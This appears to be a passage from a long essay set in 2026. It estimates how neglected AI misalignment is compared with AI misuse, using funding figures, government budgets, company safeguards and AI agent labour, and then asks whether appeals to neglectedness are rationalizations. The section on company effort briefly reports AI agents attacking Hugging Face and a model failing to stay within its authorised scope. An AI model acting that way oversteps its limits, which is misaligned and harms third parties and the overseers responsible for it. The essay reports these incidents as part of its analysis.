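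### Philanthropic money

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed about as much in August 2026 as in all of 2025. Some of the new money is clearly for misalignment, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The foundation's biosecurity grants are smaller but also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026.

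The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists 13 funders. Their AI safety giving totals about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. If yearly spending is the right measure of neglectedness and returns are logarithmic, that increase cuts the value of the next dollar by about 70%.

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some money appears twice because one funder passes it to another, and several entries are forecasts. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, for example, is a target from a web page that Longview has since taken down. Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but it had not published a list of them by November. Some commitments also cover more than one year of work. Coefficient Giving's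 grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and its $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three.

Manifund does not divide the money by risk, but some funders lean towards misuse. Macroscopic, which plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, names misuse as one of its three AI safety priorities, alongside AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme covers biological and cyber threats as well as model safety and AI's effects on young people. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund lists power concentration as a topic, which few of the other descriptions do. The fund has €50 million to spend across all its topics over three to seven years.

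### Government money

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for both misalignment and misuse risks. Its parent ministry, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million for each year after that until 2029/30. DSIT reports that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

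The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project specifically targets misalignment. According to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund has £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

In October 2026 the British government announced much larger sums to counter misuse. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and another £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Another £60 million will go to cyber defence by AI agents, and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.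 OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits for the biosecurity work.

These budgets support the claim that governments will act against misuse for their own reasons, at least in Britain. The cybersecurity spending may also help against misalignment, since a network that keeps out criminals has some chance of keeping out a rogue AI agent.

### Developers' safeguards

Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it told investors that it blocks misuse with strict guardrails and "trusted access" programmes. Filters and monitoring run continuously while customers use a model, so their cost grows with sales. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs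 at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, which covers developing models and serving customers. At that rate, safeguards would cost about $180 million a year if they took 1% of this spending and about $900 million if they took 5%. The lower figure is about five times the Alignment Project's fund.

The main figures are these:

| Risk | Coverage | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Full-time staff of 115 AI safety organisations | about 1,100 | September 2025 | List of organisations |
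| Both | Safety staff at four AI companies | about 373 | March 2026 | Olson |
| Both | Gifts by 13 AI safety funders, partly forecast, with some double counting | $1.85 billion | 2026 | Manifund, added up |
| Both | One foundation's grants for technical safety, security and field-building | over $1 billion | 2026, forecast | Coefficient Giving |
| Both | AI Security Institute, yearly budget | £60 million | 2026/27 | DSIT |
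| Both | AI Security Institute, additional money | £120 million | October 2026 | The Straits Times |
| Misalignment | Alignment Project, whole fund | £27 million | February 2026 | DSIT |
| Misuse | One foundation's biosecurity grants, including work unrelated to AI | over $150 million | January to September 2026 | Coefficient Giving |
| Misuse | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | October 2026 | The Straits Times |
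| Misuse | Two British cyber-defence programmes | £130 million | October 2026 | Eastern Eye |
| Misuse, indirect | Biological surveillance and countermeasures | £65 million | October 2026 | Eastern Eye |
| Misuse | Model credits for biosecurity, in kind | up to £200 million | October 2026 | Eastern Eye |

### The ratio under two boundaries

Turning these figures into a ratio takes some guesses. Suppose that half of the $1.85 billion goes to misalignment, a quarter to misuse, and the rest to governance, forecasting and training that serve both. Suppose also that the AI Security Institute splits its money evenly between misalignment and misuse, and that a pound is worth $1.33. The British grants count in full, although the government will probably spend them over several years.

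The wide-boundary estimate is based on a round figure of $200 billion for the world's yearly spending on ordinary cybersecurity, and on the assumption that 5% of it is as useful against AI misuse as money spent for that purpose.

| What counts | Misalignment | Misuse | Misuse spending per $1 on misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | $0.93 billion | $0.61 billion | $0.66 |
| Narrow: philanthropy and direct British programmes | $1.08 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.96 |
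| Wide: the same, plus indirect work against misuse | $1.08 billion | about $11 billion | about $10 |
| Wide on both sides: also $1 billion of useful commercial work on misalignment | $2.08 billion | about $11 billion | about $5 |

On the narrow count, the two risks are about equally neglected. Misalignment led by 12.5 to 1 in the invented example because misuse had ten times the money. If misuse instead has $0.96 for every dollar that goes to misalignment, and scale and tractability are unchanged, the lead shrinks to 1.2 to 1. On the wide count, the lead is still roughly 12.5 to 1.

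The assumption that 5% of cybersecurity spending counts as effort against misuse affects the result more than any of the published figures. If all of it counted, misuse would get about $190 for every dollar spent on misalignment. 80,000 Hours recommends excluding indirect effort from neglectedness, but the same judgement then has to be made when estimating solvability. Doubling the $1.04 billion of direct work would raise useful effort against misuse from about $11 billion to $12 billion. If doubling all useful effort would solve 10% of the problem, doubling only the direct work would solve about 1.3%. An analyst who counts only direct work in the spending ratio but keeps the 10% has therefore left out the security industry altogether.

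The narrow count also leaves out the AI companies. If safeguards did take 5% of Anthropic's computing bill, counting that spending alone would raise the ratio from $0.96 to about $1.80. Counting the company's spending on alignment research would then lower it by an unknown amount.

Philanthropists already spend more on misalignment than on misuse under these assumptions, while the British government spends more on misuse. The claim that nobody funds alignment research is fairly accurate for governments, but has been out of date for foundations for some years.

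### Company effort in 2026

Companies also moved effort towards safety in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic reassigned engineers to security and related work and, according to The Indian Express, delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

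These decisions show that firms now have a commercial reason to work on at least some kinds of misalignment. Customers will not knowingly buy an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the unintended results of AI autonomy among the risks to investors. The sums at stake are also large compared with the grants. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If revenue continued at the same rate and holding back a model for a month cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $136 million, nearly as much as the Resolution grant.

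This motive seems to have limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus closely and thought that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company will voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will slow development only if the whole industry does. On his reading, its core business plan is for AI systems to improve AI systems, and it expects to lose to rivals otherwise. A company in that position has good reason to fix failures that would embarrass it this year, but less reason to look for failures that would appear only after several more generations of models, the kind Guest and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

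It is also unclear which risk the reassigned engineers are working on. Better security both keeps out human attackers and contains rogue agents, so their work is a direct effort against misuse and partly an indirect one against misalignment. Counting them all as alignment researchers would overstate how crowded alignment research has become.

Publications are another rough measure of company effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog analysis from January 2026, found that safety work's share of company publications had fallen steadily at Anthropic and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The author acknowledged that Anthropic's safety work might be holding steady while its product teams published more. The analysis came before the summer's incidents.

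### Money that has not arrived

Current spending may be the wrong measure of neglectedness if much more money is coming. If a dollar spent in 2028 will be as useful as a dollar spent today, the value of an additional dollar depends on the total that everyone will spend before the problem is settled.

Funding will probably keep increasing. Coefficient Giving is planning for a possible wave of new donations, and Anthropic's listing could supply some of it by letting shareholders sell their shares and donate the proceeds. Astralis, another funder in Manifund's bulletin, aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. Governments may also spend more on misuse after each attack.

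Suppose that misalignment and misuse each get $1 billion this year. Spending on misalignment then doubles every year for three years, while spending on misuse grows by half each year. Over the four years, misalignment receives $15 billion and misuse about $8.1 billion. The two look equally neglected today, but misalignment is about 1.8 times as crowded when later spending is included.

That calculation values late money the same as early money. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If the value of a dollar halves with each year of delay, the totals become $4 billion and $2.7 billion, and the ratio falls to 1.5 to 1. Expected money should count, but at a discount that reflects how much worse late work is. The discount may well be steeper for alignment research, which builds on earlier results, than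 for monitoring accounts for suspicious behaviour.

Forecasts of this kind are fragile. The doubling was invented, and Longview's withdrawn target shows how quickly even a funder's own plans can change.

### When agents do the research

Headcounts also leave out work done by AI agents. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If that many ran all year, they would work about 263 million hours, as many as 131,000 people working 2,000 hours each. Most of them presumably do ordinary engineering, but if 1% did safety research, they would work as many hours as about 1,300 people, more than the number of people on the 2025 list.

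Those 300 agents would cost $10.5 million a year at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. An hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's time. If an agent achieved a tenth as much per hour, the equivalent of 1,300 researchers would fall to 130. The fraction probably varies by task, and it may be close to zero for deciding what to study.

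Counting money avoids part of the difficulty, because a million dollars raises a $1 billion budget by 0.1% whether it pays for people or for agents. If workers on both risks can buy agents at the same price and use them equally well, cheap labour speeds up both and doesn't affect the comparison. Even then, a headcount could be misleading. Suppose 500 people work on each risk, and agents do ten times as much work as the people on misuse but only the same amount as the people on misalignment. Total labour is then equivalent to 5,500 people on misuse and 1,000 on misalignment, but the headcount shows no difference.

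AI agents may well be more useful against misuse than against misalignment, because much of the defensive work has a clear target, such as finding out whether software has a particular flaw. In October 2026 AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and governments and companies took sites offline while they protected themselves. Agents can also work on misalignment, but mostly on failures that somebody has already built a test for.

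AI agents already working on misuse count as existing effort, so they make misuse less neglected. Cheap agents also increase the good that each new dollar does. These two effects cancel if new grants and the existing budget buy agents on the same terms. An analyst who counts only the first effect will favour misalignment too much, and one who counts only the second will favour misuse too much.

The effects do not cancel when somebody gives the labour away. The credits that OpenAI and Anthropic promised for British biosecurity add to the effort against misuse without increasing what another donor's grant can buy. They are worth up to about $266 million. At $4 an hour, the full amount would buy 66 million agent-hours, about as many hours as 33,000 people work in a year, although the real work may need more expensive models. Manifund's table leaves out the $250 million of compute that NVIDIA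 has promised over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That compute will help with both risks.

Companies can also redirect agents much faster than a field can train people. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its 30,000 agents to alignment research, the hours spent on it would rise many times over within a day. A student who chose misalignment because so few people work on it could find, halfway through a doctorate, that the field was doing ten times as much work with almost the same number of people.

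Some human work would still be scarce. Suppose only fifty people in each field can define a research problem well, and each can direct at most twenty AI agents. Once a field has 1,000 agents, more computing power adds nothing, even if the field's budget looks small, but one more such person raises its output by 2%. For a researcher with that skill, the relevant count is the number of such people already working on each risk. A donor would do best to pay for finding or training more of them.

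## Whether neglectedness serves as a rationalization

Foundations now give alignment research so much money that anyone who calls it neglected has to say what they are comparing it with. Some people who still call it neglected without a comparison are probably relying on old figures. Critics suspect that others chose the problem because of their skills, interests, employer or friends, and cite neglectedness because it sounds like a better reason.

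The charge is that neglectedness made no difference to the choice. The same person would have joined the field even if it had been ten times as crowded, and would have given another reason. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned about a different mistake, giving neglectedness too much weight because it is the easiest factor to estimate. Someone who makes that mistake changes her mind too readily and abandons a good problem as soon as other people take it up, whereas someone who is rationalizing keeps her choice however crowded the field becomes.

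### Why people suspect it

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines a man named Oliver who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is best for that too. The best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the standards overlap, so Oliver probably already favored the opera and looked for reasons to support it.

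A machine-learning researcher who has always enjoyed alignment problems and then concludes that alignment is also the best thing to work on looks a little like Oliver. The more options she considered, the more suspicious this is. Suppose that her tastes are unrelated to the merits of the problems, and that a rationalizer always declares her favourite problem the best. An honest analyst would find her favourite on top half the time if she compared two problems, but only one time in twenty if she compared twenty. A listener who began with a 20% suspicion of rationalizing should raise it to 33% in the first case and 83% in the second. The coincidence is therefore weak evidence of rationalizing if she chose only between misalignment and misuse, and much stronger evidence if she surveyed every cause in the world and chose the subject of her doctorate.

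Lewis also looks for beliefs that should have changed but did not. Many people adopt effective altruism and then find new reasons to keep the career they already had, and he suspects he did the same when he stayed in medicine. An alignment researcher who joined because the field was tiny should have reconsidered as it grew, or at least moved to a part that is still small.

A community can be biased even if each member reasons honestly. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, gives the example of cryptocurrency start-ups. Most of their business plans make sense only if bitcoin rises at least fivefold, so nearly everyone who works at them is optimistic about bitcoin. Similarly, people who think alignment is hopeless or overcrowded tend not to become alignment researchers, so a student who asks alignment researchers about the field will rarely hear those views.

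Zhang expects self-serving reasoning to be worse where people seldom find out whether they were right. That condition fits misalignment better than misuse, because a company that monitors its customers sometimes catches an attacker, while nobody can observe a takeover that an alignment researcher prevented. Zhang later said the evidence was strong enough only to show that effective altruists do some motivated reasoning. A year after publishing the post, Zhang knew of no decision it had improved.

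### The charge against each priority

Alignment researchers are easy to accuse of using neglectedness as a rationalization. Many of them find the problems fascinating, and their funders often belong to the same community. One alignment researcher outside effective altruism has argued that these funders like work on questions where nobody has yet agreed on a method, which gives grantees a reason never to agree on one. Such work also lets grantees avoid proposing policies, which might divide the community and upset donors. An engineer who makes a company's models more obedient can likewise say that she works on a neglected problem, even though her employer would have paid for the work anyway.

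People who work on misuse are open to the same suspicion. Some critics think that work against small-scale misuse gives companies an excuse for building dangerous systems. A company shows that its model refuses to help terrorists, then talks as if it had dealt with misuse in general, which makes building the model seem to carry little risk. Power concentration is left out of the discussion, which suits companies and governments because they would be the culprits. The company can appeal to neglectedness too, since hardly anyone else can put safeguards on its models.

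People on either side can be accused of using neglectedness as a rationalization, so the accusation cannot show which side is right. But it can help in judging how much weight to give a particular person's claim. A biosecurity specialist's claim that alignment is the more neglected problem is better evidence than the same claim from an alignment researcher.

### Neglect for good reasons

An honest appeal to neglectedness can also fail, because other people may have good reasons to neglect a problem. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when the reasons are bad. One bad reason is that people do not value the result. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about an outcome ten times as much as the average person should expect ten times the impact, by her own standards, from working on it. Its main example is future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything.

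Some problems are neglected for a good reason, because nobody knows how to approach them. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on why nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity while he was there, although any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize: "we do not have an attack". Ageing is a milder case, neglected partly because many scientists think it would be very hard to prevent.

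The obstacle can also be practical. A commenter on the same post imagined a brilliant scheme to cut air pollution in China that no one could fund because of rules on foreign funding. Power concentration may be neglected for a similar reason, because outsiders cannot put controls on the head of an AI company unless the company lets them.

Misalignment has probably been neglected for both kinds of reason. Its victims would include future generations, and in its early years few academics considered the subject respectable. But another commenter roughly estimated that researchers had already put 100,000 hours into technical alignment without agreeing on a solution, and took that as evidence that the problem is especially hard.

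In the invented example, suppose others may have stayed away from misalignment because extra work would achieve nothing, and the analyst's tractability figure ignores this possibility. A 50% chance that it is true would cut misalignment's lead from 12.5 to 6.25, and a 92% chance would remove the lead. On the narrow count of 2026 spending, where misalignment led by only 1.2 to 1, a 17% chance would be enough to remove the lead. If her tractability figure already allows for such doubts, she should not discount for them again.

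To find out which kind of neglect it is, 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether there is any reason to expect markets, governments and other altruists to fail to solve the problem. It also suggests asking whether the research is new or falls between two disciplines, since academics tend to neglect such areas. Only part of misalignment still passes the first test, because companies now have commercial reasons to fix the failures that would embarrass them soon.

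### Whether people apply it to their own problem

Someone who sincerely relies on neglectedness should accept it when it counts against her own field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks from AI. If fifty people work on power concentration, it is twenty times as neglected as misalignment, a wider gap than the tenfold one that favored misalignment over misuse in the invented example.

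An alignment researcher applies neglectedness selectively if she cites it as a reason not to work on misuse but ignores it when the alternative is power concentration. She may have a good answer, perhaps that the field of power concentration is so young that early work achieves little, or that she knows no constitutional law. But these are arguments from tractability and personal fit, and she should accept the same kind of argument from a misuse specialist who declines to move to alignment.

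Misuse specialists can also fail this test. A specialist who defines misuse narrowly and alignment broadly will make misuse look neglected.

### Whether the ranking moves when the counts move

The other test is whether people change their ranking as a field becomes less neglected, and 80,000 Hours has published enough dated statements to try it. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (July 2025) says that it has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Spending on AI risk has risen about 200-fold from the earliest figure available, $9 million, which Sadoff's student blog post *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area* (May 2020) took from 80,000 Hours. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile, gives about $50 million for 2020. The later amounts below are the totals for Manifund's 13 funders, and the neglectedness scores come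 from 80,000 Hours' own table.

| Yearly spending on AI risk | Neglectedness score | What 80,000 Hours said |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million (figure quoted in 2020) | 8.1 | Most pressing problem since 2016 |
| $50 million (2020) | 6.6 | A bigger threat than any other issue it knew of (2022) |
| $570 million (2025) | 4.5 | "Highest priority", and still neglected (July 2025) |
| $1.85 billion (2026, partly forecast) | 3.5 | Power-seeking AI first in its list of core problems (July 2026) |

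The amounts do not cover exactly the same work, but the differences are small compared with the growth. AI risk lost about 4.6 points of neglectedness and still ranked first, although 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when scores differ by 4 points. Solvability alone could not have made up the loss, because Sadoff reports a solvability score of 4 and the scale ends at 8.

The danger may have come to look larger or more urgent. 80,000 Hours notes that Metaculus forecasters have cut their median estimate of the time to artificial general intelligence since 2020, from 50 years to five. A simpler explanation is that the ranking never depended much on neglectedness. The reason 80,000 Hours gives for focusing on AI in 2016 is about scale, since the arrival of machines smarter than people would be one of the biggest events in history. A problem that leads by six points can lose 4.6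 and still come first, and a label such as "highest priority" does not show how much of the lead is left. None of this is rationalization if scale was always the main reason. But in 2025, calling the problem neglected added much less to the case than it would have ten years earlier.

The rankings within AI risk have moved more. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) gave that problem its own profile in April 2025, and 80,000 Hours listed it second among its core problems by July 2026. Neglectedness supports this change, since about 1,000 people work on alignment and far fewer on power concentration.

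80,000 Hours placed "catastrophic AI misuse" lower, among its emerging priorities. On the narrow count, foundations and governments spend about as much against misuse as against misalignment, so neglectedness does not explain the lower ranking. Misuse may rank lower because 80,000 Hours lists engineered pandemics separately as a core problem, and that category covers much of the misuse that people fear most.

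Coefficient Giving's spending is harder to interpret. It committed 5.6 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. The ratio for 2026 will be at most about 6.7 if its forecast for AI is right. In that time its AI grants grew about sixfold. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, a foundation that large should hold the split steady as its budget grows, but a foundation that repeats last year's proportions would produce the same figures. Its argument for spending faster, that early money is worth more than late money, does not depend on neglectedness.

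An individual can make the second test stricter by writing down in advance the level of spending on misalignment at which she would switch to misuse. In the invented example, where misuse gets $2 billion, misalignment should stop being the better choice when spending on it reaches $2.5 billion. If she cannot name such a figure, neglectedness is probably not among her reasons.

### What a bad motive proves

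As Lewis notes, a bad motive does not make an argument false, since Oliver could be biased and still be right about the opera. He adds that listeners should still discount what partisans say, because partisans select their evidence. People inside a field may also know things that outsiders don't. To separate knowledge from bias, he suggests checking whether insiders have predicted later changes in expert opinion, and whether people who heard the arguments in a different order reach different conclusions.

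Analysts usually can't check every figure, so they need to care who supplied it, because small biases add up. Zhang quotes a consultant who wrote an article on the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company that made it. When he reread it about ten years later, he found that he had tilted nearly every choice slightly in the device's favour. The reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable by itself, and he had believed at the time that he was being objective.

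Comparing misalignment with misuse takes six estimates, three for each problem. If someone shifts each estimate by a factor of 1.5 in favour of the problem she prefers, the ratio between the problems changes by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. That would account for nearly all of the 12.5 to 1 ratio in the invented example, though nobody would object to any single figure. She could ask someone who favours the other problem to choose the six numbers, and see how much of the lead remains.

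Biased estimates should also err mostly in one direction, but corrections to the 2025 list of AI safety organisations went in both. People who fund this work don't always reach the conclusions they would like, either. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reports that Luke Muehlhauser thought almost all the AI governance projects he examined were as likely to do harm as good.

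People choosing a career often don't need to rationalize their choice, because skill and interest are legitimate reasons for it. 80,000 Hours gives up to 4 points for personal fit, a hundredfold difference, which exceeds any plausible gap in neglectedness between misalignment and misuse on the narrow count. A researcher who picks alignment because she is exceptionally good at it is using the framework correctly. She should give that as her reason, so that students with different skills don't follow her into the field because they think it is neglected. She should also be a little wary of her own fit score, since 80,000 Hours warns that people underestimate how knowledgeable and passionate they could become about a new problem.
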